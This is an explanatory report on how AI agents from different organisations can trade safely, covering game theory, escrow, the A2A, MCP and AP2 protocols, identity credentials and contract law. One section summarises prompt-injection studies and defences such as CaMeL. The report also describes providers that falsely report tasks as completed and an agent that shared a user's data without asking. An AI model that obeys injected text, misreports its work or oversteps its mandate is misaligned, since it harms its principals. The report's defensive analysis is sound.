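# Protocols and commitment mechanisms for transactions between AI agents that do not know each other

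## Why agents that are strangers fail to trade, and what shared rules can change

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying or contracting, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents from different organisations have begun to hire and pay one another, sometimes when their principals have never dealt with each other before. Two kinds of tool are meant to make such deals safe. Protocols are public sets of rules that independently built agents can follow for the form and order of messages or payments. A commitment device is anything that makes a promise costly or impossible to break, such as a deposit, a contract or fixed code. Some of these tools are new software and some are centuries old, but they all address the same problem, which a small purchase can illustrate.

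### A job with $80 to gain

A client agent, the side that orders and pays, needs a table of customer records cleaned. The clean table is worth $140 to the client's principal. A provider agent that the client has never met offers to do the work for $100, and the work costs the provider $60. If the deal goes through, each side gains $40, for a total of $80.

Suppose the client pays the $100 first. If the provider delivers, it spends $60 and ends with $40. If it does nothing, it keeps the full $100. A provider that cares only about its earnings on this job therefore does nothing, and the client loses $100. A client that foresees this refuses to pay, so the job never happens and the $80 is lost.

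Reversing the order does not help. If the provider delivers first, the client has a table worth $140 and ends up $40 ahead if it pays or $140 ahead if it disappears. The provider foresees a loss of $60 and declines. Splitting the bill does not help either. If the client owes $50 in advance and $50 on delivery, it still does better by withholding the second half. The provider would then spend $60 to earn $50, so it takes the first $50 and leaves without delivering.

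The client may refuse to pay first even if it thinks the provider will probably deliver. If it puts the chance of delivery at *p*, its expected gain from paying first is 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The provider can expect to gain from delivering first only if it puts the chance of payment above 60%. Strangers have little evidence for estimating these chances, and the other side's assurances don't help because a cheat would give the same ones.

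Economic historians call this the fundamental problem of exchange. Greif (2000) wrote in *The fundamental problem of exchange* that people trade only if they can commit beforehand to meeting their obligations afterwards, because in any exchange "some time elapses between the quid and the quo". Greif modelled the problem as a game in which one player may start a trade and the other may then honour it or gain more by reneging. The only stable outcome is that the first player never starts a trade. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in 1651, writing in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after".

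### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The two agents would still face the problem if they moved at the same moment, each sending its half without seeing what the other does. The table lists their gains in dollars, with the client's first and the provider's second.

| | Provider delivers | Provider sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 40, 40 | −100, 100 |
| Client does not pay | 140, −60 | 0, 0 |

If the provider delivers, the client gets $140 by not paying and $40 by paying. If the provider sends nothing, the client gets $0 by not paying and loses $100 by paying. Not paying is better for the client in both cases, and the same comparison leads the provider to send nothing.

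This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with two people who would each like to swap caps, and notes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it. The usual form is symmetric. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation between language models, use these payoffs:

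| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating in this game, because it yields 3 instead of 2 when the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and a player that leaves it by cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but it is not an equilibrium because either can move from 2 to 3 by defecting.

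For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The result therefore does not depend on suspicion or on any view about the other side's character. It does depend on the players caring only about their own payoffs and meeting only once. Neither assumption holds for all people, but it would be unwise to count on software being more cooperative, because the recent language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout in one-off games of this type.

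A credible commitment would change the outcome. Such a commitment is a promise that its maker will find it best to keep when the time comes, or will be unable to break. The promise "I will cooperate" is not credible on its own, because making it does not change the payoffs in the table. But if both players accept a fine of 2 for defecting, and a third party is certain to collect it, defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1 against a cooperator and 1 − 2 = −1 against a defector. Cooperating still yields 2 and 0, so it is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

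Which players must be bound depends on whether they move simultaneously or in sequence. In the simultaneous game, one player's promise to cooperate unconditionally is useless even if it is unbreakable, because the other player then defects and collects 3. Either both players must be bound, or one must be bound to a conditional promise ("I cooperate if you do"). When the client pays first, only the provider needs to be bound, because the client has already done its part.

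This solution depends mostly on the condition "certain to collect it". Hobbes's answer was a common power with the force to compel both sides. Greif allows for courts, but also for private arrangements in which a cheat loses its reputation and future business. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) list modern examples: performance bonds in construction, liability insurance for doctors and lawyers, escrow (payment locked until an agreed condition is met) in online shopping, and margin requirements in financial markets. In most current agent services, they write, the user just pays in advance and bears the risk. Some of them work for companies in the agent-payments business, so they have an interest in describing a gap. Still, their description fits the arithmetic above, with one addition: a buyer who pays in advance today is often dealing with a named company that has other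 customers to lose, which a nameless provider does not.

### Signatures, ledgers and programs that hold money

Much of the recent work on trade between agents consists of attempts to use cryptography in place of the missing enforcer, and a few tools come up often.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the client and the provider both store the hash of the job description, neither can later pass off a different description as the original.

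A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. The check does not reveal who the holder is or whether the holder keeps promises.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, usually with no bank or company in charge. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how it works. The network collects signed transactions into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash and breaks the link to the next block, so the other computers can detect the change. On open networks, anyone can create an account without giving a name, which suits cheats as well as honest agents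 that have no earlier relationship.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them by rules that no single party can override. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one agent using such a contract to hire another. The hiring agent deposits the payment, the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays. The paper argues that agents need this because nobody can sue them in court. Software can't be sued, but a client can sue the provider's principal if it can identify the principal and the sum is worth a lawsuit, which $100 rarely is. Checking the work is a harder problem. The contract can confirm that a file with a certain hash has arrived, but it cannot determine whether an agent cleaned customer records well unless the parties turn "well" into a test that a computer can run or name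 an evaluator, a party or program that decides whether the work meets the agreement.

A stablecoin is a token on a blockchain that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed price, most often one US dollar, typically by holding reserves. Bitcoin and similar currencies can move several per cent in a day, which is a problem if a contract has to hold $100 for a week. A stablecoin mostly removes that risk, but its users have to rely on the issuer.

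### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

Training agents to be honest traders is worth doing, but a client can choose only its own agent and has no say over how a stranger trained the provider. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 against one that defects.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to the agent itself, such as fine-tuning and prompting, from agent infrastructure, which it defines as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with each other and the world. The paper compares this to road safety. Driver training improves individual drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras affect everyone on the road, including poorly trained drivers. The two kinds of measure complement each other, because even the best protocol won't stop an agent from signing bad deals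 if an attacker can persuade it to sign anything.

Chan and colleagues give infrastructure three functions. Attribution connects actions and properties to a particular agent or to the people behind it. It includes binding an agent to a legal identity, certifying its behaviour, and giving each running copy an identifier. With attribution, the client in the $100 job would know whom to pursue. Interaction includes separate channels for agent traffic, points at which a human can step in, common message formats, and commitment devices such as escrow and smart contracts. Response deals with what has gone wrong, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo an action, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

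The paper catalogues proposals without testing them, and it acknowledges how they could fail. Certificates, for example, can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites, often carried out no checks, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. Rollbacks have a similar weakness, since developers and users who can easily reverse mistakes have less reason to prevent them. Some proposals also depend on wide adoption: a message format or an identity scheme is of little use until others recognise it, whereas rollbacks and human checkpoints are useful to the first organisation that installs them.

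### Why the open internet is the hard case

A deal needs more or less of this infrastructure depending on who already has power over both agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

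Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If it owned both the client and the provider, the $100 would move from one of its budgets to another, so it would gain nothing if the provider cheated. Errors could still occur, but the agents would have no conflict of interest. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. The operator can hold the payment, hear complaints and expel a cheat, so the two agents can trade without trusting each other as long as both trust the operator.

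Open environments have no such operator, so nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, order a refund or shut an agent down. Shared standards are voluntary and bind only the agents that adopt them. The lack of reliable identities is the most damaging gap, because an agent that takes the $100 can use a new identity for its next deal and avoid punishment. There are already signs that agents correspond only loosely to people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per principal.

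An organisation can stay out of the open tier, or enter it with an agent that can do very little. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that the companies they consulted, including marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, mainly used agents internally or tightly restricted customer-facing ones. Systems of deliberately connected agents were rare, so trade between agents with no common authority is still a small market. But a client that deals only with known partners forgoes the $80 whenever the best provider is a stranger.

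### Five ways to change the outcome

Better communication alone will not recover that money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that two leading protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol for discovery and messaging, deal with communication and not with trust. They let a client place the order, after which the provider still compares $100 with $40. The same goes for an agent's description of its own merits. Of the six bases for trust between agents in a classification by Hu and Rong, which *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites, "claim" is the one that asks least of a cheat. The others are brief, proof, stake, reputation and constraint, and several of them reappear among the changes that could get the data cleaned:

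- Lock the money. If the client puts the $100 where neither side can take it alone, the provider cannot collect without delivering and the client cannot take the table for free.
- Verify the work. A lock needs a test for opening it. If the test accepts junk that costs $5 to produce, the provider earns $95 by sending junk and $40 by doing the job.
- Make the past visible. Cheating brings the provider $60 more than delivering. If later clients can see what it did and stay away, two lost jobs at $40 each outweigh that, unless the provider can start again under a new name.
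- Rewrite the payoffs. A penalty of more than $60 for taking the money and sending nothing leaves a cheat with less than the $40 it would have earned honestly.
- Let each side inspect the other's code. A client could then run a program that pays only if the provider's program is certain to deliver, which is the idea behind program equilibrium.

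## How agents find each other and exchange messages

The client with the customer records has to find an agent that offers the work and describe the job in a form that an unfamiliar agent can process before it can use any lock, test or penalty. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write custom code for every pair of agents that need to exchange messages. Connecting 20 agents from 20 vendors to one another would mean writing code for 190 pairs. With a shared protocol, each agent needs only one implementation of the same rules, or 20 in total.

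The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is the main attempt to supply such rules. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that hosts several agent standards (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026).

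### From the agent card to the finished table

A provider that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a structured text file at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name and operator, the addresses where the agent accepts requests, the ways a client can log in, and the agent's skills. Each skill has a description, tags, example requests and the formats the agent accepts and returns. The card has no field for a price, so the two agents have to agree on the $100 in their messages or through another protocol.

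The client can fetch the card only if it already has the domain. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A has no standard registry, so clients rely on catalogues that others curate. Skills have no standard vocabulary either. If one provider lists "data hygiene" and another "record deduplication", the client has to use its language model to determine which fits the job.

Once the client has chosen a provider, it logs in and sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The provider can answer immediately, which suits a quick question, or open a task. Each task has its own identifier and moves through the states below.

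| Task state | In the data-cleaning job |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The provider has accepted the request for processing |
| Working | The provider is cleaning the records |
| Input required | The provider asks which of two conflicting addresses to keep |
| Authorisation required | The provider needs a database login or a human's approval |
| Completed | The provider reports that it has finished |
| Failed | The provider reports that it could not finish |
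| Cancelled | The job has stopped after a cancellation |
| Rejected | The provider has declined the job |

The client can keep a connection open to receive updates, check the task's state from time to time, or register an address for the provider to send notices to. The clean table arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task.

The last four states are final, so a task that reaches one accepts no further messages. If the client opens the table and finds half the records still dirty, it has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one through a shared conversation identifier. The provider reports its own progress, so it may mark a task "completed" when the work is unfinished, either by mistake or to deceive the client.

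Throughout the exchange, the client sees the card, the states and whatever the provider returns, but not the provider's model, memory or tools. Businesses need this opacity to protect their methods, but it also means the client cannot tell whether the provider checked each record or guessed.

### Tools and data behind the agent

To clean the records, the provider might look up postal addresses in an outside database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers this kind of connection. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The agent's software requests the list of tools, the language model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server runs it and returns the result. In an example from the MCP project's blog, a file-saving tool takes a folder identifier and a file.

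MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The maintainers aim to release the next on March 30, 2027. The July version made the core of the protocol stateless, so a server doesn't need to keep a record of earlier requests, and any copy of it can answer the next one. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts both MCP and A2A.

*A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) calls MCP the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its own tools, and A2A the horizontal layer, which connects agents to each other. In the $100 job, the client delegates over A2A, and the provider looks up addresses over MCP without the client seeing it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same server can offer both protocols and an agent may handle the calls to an MCP tool. The caller normally has to wait for an MCP call to return, but *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks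 Extension* (Agentic AI Foundation) describes an extension for longer jobs that makes MCP calls more like A2A tasks. A client has much the same reasons to be cautious about using a stranger's tool as about hiring a stranger's agent.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, and some use it on a large scale. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps. But phone makers and app developers usually have contracts with each other, so such deployments show that the messages work but provide little evidence about trade between strangers. Public agent cards are less common. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that serve one at the standard path, and 258 of them (61%) conform to version 1.0.0.

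### Announcing, bidding and awarding

Researchers were designing protocols for software agents decades before language models. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task to many agents, those that can do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. A2A has no built-in auction, but a client can imitate one by sending the same request to several providers and comparing the replies.

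Smith designed Contract Net for machines working together on one problem, where a bid was an honest estimate. Among strangers, an auction can favor dishonest providers if the client pays in advance and takes the lowest bid. Cleaning the records costs an honest provider $60, so it will not bid less than that, but a provider that intends to deliver nothing has no costs and can bid $50.

KQML, a message language from the early 1990s, labelled each message with the act it performed, such as asking or telling. FIPA-ACL, a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined 22 of these acts in terms of the agents' mental states. To inform another agent of something, for example, the sender had to believe it and intend the receiver to believe it too.

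Computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. If a provider sends "the table is clean" when the table is dirty, an observer cannot tell whether the provider broke the rules of the language or made an honest mistake. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), a proposal for communication between people's personal agents, lists this flaw among the reasons the first generation of agent languages failed, along with the burden of shared vocabularies and a poor fit with the web. The objection is stronger for language models, whose "beliefs" are harder to determine than the entries in a 1990s database.

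Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result): if the condition comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the result. On the $100 job it could work like this:

- **Create.** The provider accepts the order, which creates C(provider, client, client pays $100, provider delivers the clean table by Friday). It owes nothing yet. Once the client pays, it owes the table.
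- **Discharge.** The provider delivers by Friday and the commitment ends.
- **Cancel.** The provider withdraws. The agents can agree in advance on what follows, for instance a new commitment to return the $100.

If the provider has been paid but hasn't delivered the table by the end of Friday, anyone who can read the record can see that it broke its commitment, without guessing what it believed. The agents still need a test or an evaluator to decide whether the table is "clean".

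Two conditional promises can also leave both agents waiting. If the client commits to pay once the provider delivers, and the provider commits to deliver once the client pays, neither condition is ever met. Neither agent breaks a promise, but they still lose the $80 gain. A record of a broken commitment gives a court, an escrow service or a future client something to act on, but it does not return the client's money. A2A tracks the state of the work and has no built-in equivalent of this ledger of obligations.

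### Formats that agents negotiate themselves

Fixed message formats take little computation to process but cover only what their designers foresaw. Language models can handle almost any request in ordinary English, but each message then requires a model call and may be misread. Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed a compromise called Agora in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024).

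Two Agora agents first communicate in natural language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format. Each agent's model then writes a short program, called a routine, that handles messages in that format. From then on, every message carries the hash of the document, so the receiver can pick the right routine and neither side needs to call a model. When something unusual comes up, the agents go back to natural language.

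In a simulated network of 100 agents, this cut the cost of model calls to about a fifth of the cost with natural language alone. The saving depends on how often the agents repeat an exchange. If an exchange in English costs 2 cents, and negotiating a format and writing the routines costs 10 cents, the agents break even after five exchanges (ignoring the small cost of running the routines). Two agents that work together only once save nothing unless they can reuse a document that others have already written, so a shared format becomes more valuable as more agents adopt it.

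A matching hash proves that both agents have the same document, but not that they interpret it the same way. If the document asks for "no duplicates", one agent's routine may merge two customers who share a name while the other's keeps them apart. Without a model processing the messages, the mismatch can go unnoticed for many exchanges.

### What a valid message leaves open

A dishonest agent can send messages that satisfy every rule of A2A. The provider writes its own agent card, and nothing in the format tests whether the agent has the skills listed there or intends to do the work.

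An attacker can copy a trusted provider's card and change only the address, so that the client sends its customer records to the attacker. Version 1.0 therefore sets out how a provider can sign its card and how a client can check the signature. As Ghumare points out, the signature shows only that the card is unaltered, and the client still has to decide whether to deal with the key's holder. The foundation's announcement overstates what signed cards do when it describes them as a means of "cryptographic identity verification".

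When the client logs in, it proves that it holds a valid credential, but not that its principal has authorized it to spend $100 or send customer records to another company. The data company Eon found a similar gap in its own assistant. Its engineering team reports in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. The team would still choose A2A. Protocols outside A2A address these gaps, with signed mandates for authority and x402 for payment. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a blockchain standard designed to supply the trust layer that A2A leaves unspecified.

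### When an agent obeys a stranger's text

A language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of words, with no reliable barrier between them. A provider can therefore put an instruction in its agent card, its reply or the work it delivers, and the client's model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agent cards are an obvious place for it because the client's model reads them before the two sides have agreed on anything.

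*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested whether agents could be made to run malicious code. In the first version of the study, 41% of 17 models ran it after a direct injection, and 82% did when the request came from another agent. In a revised version with 18 models, the figures were 94% and 100%. Misplaced trust in other agents explains much of the first result but little of the second, because almost every model in the revised version also ran the code after a direct injection.

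False claims can spread without any instruction. In 1,908 trials, Liu gave one frontier model questions together with a wrong answer from another AI system. The model adopted the wrong answer 4.2% of the time when it could check facts fully. When it could not, it did so 54.2% of the time if the claim came first and 31.6% if it had already recorded its own answer. Labelling where the claim came from helped in only one of the study's two planned analyses. Liu treats all of these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's tool use failed, and the prompts also differed in length. Still, the gap between 4.2% and 54.2% is large enough to suggest that a client should give its agent the means to check what strangers tell it.

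Defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text have a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

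Limiting what the text can do has worked better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model sees only the principal's request and writes the plan as a program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, so it can only fill in values. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before any action. If the provider's reply contained an order to send the payment elsewhere, the order could not add a step to the plan, and the policy could block a payment to an account number taken from the reply. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with hidden attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL does not protect the client from lies. If the provider falsely reports that the table is clean, that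 report is ordinary data and passes every check.

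## Proving who an agent acts for and what it may agree to

Suppose the provider receives a validly signed order for the clean table at $100. The order might come from the company whose name is on it, from an employee with no authority to buy anything, or from an assistant that obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction. The client has similar doubts about the provider. Each side needs to know which agent it is dealing with, who is responsible for that agent, and what the agent's principal has allowed it to do.

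### Identifiers, owners and certificates

Chan and colleagues propose an agent ID for each instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Identifying only the model would not be enough, because a bank and a fraudster can run the same model. The ID also holds other information about the instance.

Identity binding connects an agent to a legally recognised person or organisation. Someone first authenticates the identity, for instance by checking a passport or company registration, and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a car's owner. An agent can be linked to several parties, including the employee who runs it, the company that employs them and an insurer that has agreed to cover losses. The link can also fail, because anyone can strip an owner's name from a file's metadata, and a thief who copies a private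 key can sign as its owner.

Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects and how much it may do without approval. Before handing over customer records, a client might want a certificate that the provider deletes them afterwards. Certifiers need a way to revoke certificates, because the operator can change the model or its instructions after the inspection. Hardware attestation can show which program is running, but it doesn't identify who will pay if the program does harm.

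### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Identity binding can work without making anyone's name public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a counterparty might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A technique called selective disclosure makes this possible, and one common version needs only hashes and a signature.

Say a bank has checked a customer's passport. It creates a credential containing the customer's name, date of birth and address, plus a field stating that a verified person controls a certain key. The bank adds a long random number, called a salt, to each field, hashes each field together with its salt, and signs the list of hashes. It gives the customer the signed list, the fields and the salts. To prove that a verified person stands behind an agent, the customer's software sends the provider the signed list and reveals only the field about the key, with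 its salt. The provider hashes the two together, finds the result in the list and checks the bank's signature. It then asks for a fresh signature from the customer's key, so a copied credential is useless without the key.

The salts stop the provider from guessing the hidden fields. Without them, it could hash every date of the past century, fewer than 40,000, and see which result matched the hash of the date of birth.

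This keeps the customer's name private, but two providers that receive the same signed list can tell that they dealt with the same customer. The credential also doesn't prevent its owner from renting it to a cheat. A provider that knows only that some real person is responsible has nobody to sue unless the bank or another intermediary keeps the name and releases it under agreed conditions, such as a court order.

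### What a mandate contains

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals mainly with authority. Google announced it in September 2025 as an extension to A2A, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has taken over its standardisation. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible, so the protocol treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. All its checks must run in deterministic code, and the screen where the user approves a purchase, called the trusted surface, must not involve a language model either.

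AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a principal has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which account. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one particular purchase. (Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".)

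| Mandate | In the $100 job | Signed by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | One cleaning job from a listed provider | User | Provider, as merchant |
| Closed checkout | The exact order the provider has offered | User if present, otherwise the agent | Provider, as merchant |
| Open payment | At most $100, to a listed provider | User | Credential provider, payment network and processor |
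| Closed payment | $100 to this provider for this order | User if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, payment network and processor |

The credential provider is the service that holds the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. In the simplest case, the user is present and confirms the finished order, as AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out:

1. The client's agent and the provider settle the order. The provider signs a description of it, including the price.
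2. The client's agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash of the provider's signed order.
3. The trusted surface shows the user what the agent is about to buy. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
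5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the provider. The provider checks the signature and compares the hash with the order it signed, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. The processor and the provider return signed receipts.

The shared hash prevents a thief from taking the payment mandate for the table and attaching it to an order for something else.

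### Buying while the user is away

If the user wants to leave before the agent has found a provider, there is no order to approve yet, so the user signs open mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The provider and the credential provider check the purchase against the user's limits. A provider that is unsure whether an order fits those limits can return an error that brings the user back to confirm it.

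In the $100 job, the principal could sign a mandate on Monday with a maximum of 10,000 cents, one permitted payee and an expiry at the end of Friday. If the agent tries to pay $104 or to pay on Saturday, the credential provider refuses. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour.

Some limits are better protected than others. A third party enforces the price and the payee, but the merchant checks whether the order contains only the permitted items, and a dishonest merchant can skip that check. The signed mandate would then be evidence against the merchant in a dispute, but only after payment.

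An agent could also try to use one open mandate several times. If it signed closed mandates for five providers at once, it could spend $500 on a $100 authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the documentation does not require them to. For repeat purchases, the user can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments, but these limits work only if somebody keeps a running count.

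AP2 also fits shops better than hired work. Its item limit lists catalogue numbers, which works for a pair of shoes in a certain size but is awkward for a task like "clean this table". Listing permitted merchants means choosing the provider in advance, while omitting the list lets the agent pay any merchant up to the cap. A merchant's entry needs only an identifier and a name, not a company registration or a website. The current specification does not cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the rules for using AP2 within the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, mandates apply only when the business and the buyer's platform both declare support.

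What the signature proves depends on who holds the key. In one arrangement, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential, and the user signs with it. In the other, the company that supplies the agent shows the user the mandate and signs with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but a merchant has only the company's word that the user agreed, and has to decide for each company whether to trust it.

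Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies more heavily on vetting the agent. An approved agent signs its request to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry. The request includes whether the agent intends to browse or buy, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, how the customer will pay, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature method, described in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, gives the agent a stable identifier. Websites previously used the browser name and network address, which impostors can fake. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* notes that the same private key signs the agent's request, the customer data and the payment data. The merchant therefore learns that a registered agent vouches for the purchase, whereas an AP2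 mandate can carry the user's own signature. An unknown provider can use Visa's registry to recognise a client's agent quickly, but the registry does not help the client judge the provider.

### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

A mandate proves that someone approved certain limits, but not that the agent understood what its principal wanted. Suppose misleading claims in a provider's agent card lead the client's agent to pick that provider over a better one. The provider then cleans the client's table by deleting every record with a missing postcode. The purchase still passes every check, because the price is $100, the payee is permitted and the date is before Friday. According to the AP2 documentation, an attacker can steer an agent to a bad choice, and the protocol relies on the limits to bound the damage.

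The agent also drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the agent misreads the request, the user's approval of the mandate is the only safeguard, and users may approve it without reading it closely. Tight limits in the mandate reduce this risk but leave the agent less to do, because a user who specifies the provider, the exact service and the price has already done most of the shopping.

An agent can give away data as well as money. In a study accepted for the CHI 2026 conference, researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. According to the web-agent company TinyFish, the agent concluded that it had to let the user's data be shared for personalised advertising, and agreed without asking the user. None of the limits in AP2 would have prevented this. A $100 cap also wouldn't stop the client's agent from sending customer records to a stranger, even though disclosing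 them could cost the principal far more than $100.

### When the agreement binds the principal

If an AI agent's promise binds anybody, it binds the person or company behind it. American law settled much of this before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), drafted in 1999, is in force in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions. The client's principal therefore can't escape the $100 order merely because no human reviewed it.

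The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It does not define when an action is attributable. The drafters of UETA reasoned that the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine. That reasoning fits a stock system that reorders printer paper below a set level, but it gives courts less guidance when an agent chooses its own steps. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate, after considering what the programmer had known. The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which do only what their code prescribes.

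Legal scholars disagree about how to extend these rules. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* cites L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm may not express enough intention to support a contract. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue instead that a principal who deploys a contracting agent cannot plead ignorance of what it did, because contract law is based on outward conduct. The $100 order would probably be binding under either view, since the principal asked for a clean table and the agent ordered one, but the disagreement matters when an agent buys something that nobody asked for.

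Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes this more broadly, as a right for customers to reverse transactions when the agent gave them no means of correcting an error, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. The official comments on the act support a narrower reading, which confines the right to human errors and leaves an electronic agent's own errors mostly to the general law of mistake.

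On that reading, the rule would not help the client in the $100 job, where no human dealt with the provider's agent. Even an individual who ordered the table by mistake would have trouble cancelling after opening it, because under the comments, access to information is itself a benefit. Another part of section 10 is more useful to software. If both sides agree on a procedure for detecting transmission errors and only one follows it, the side that followed it can cancel an order that the procedure would have shown to be wrong. For example, two agents could agree to confirm the hash of every order.

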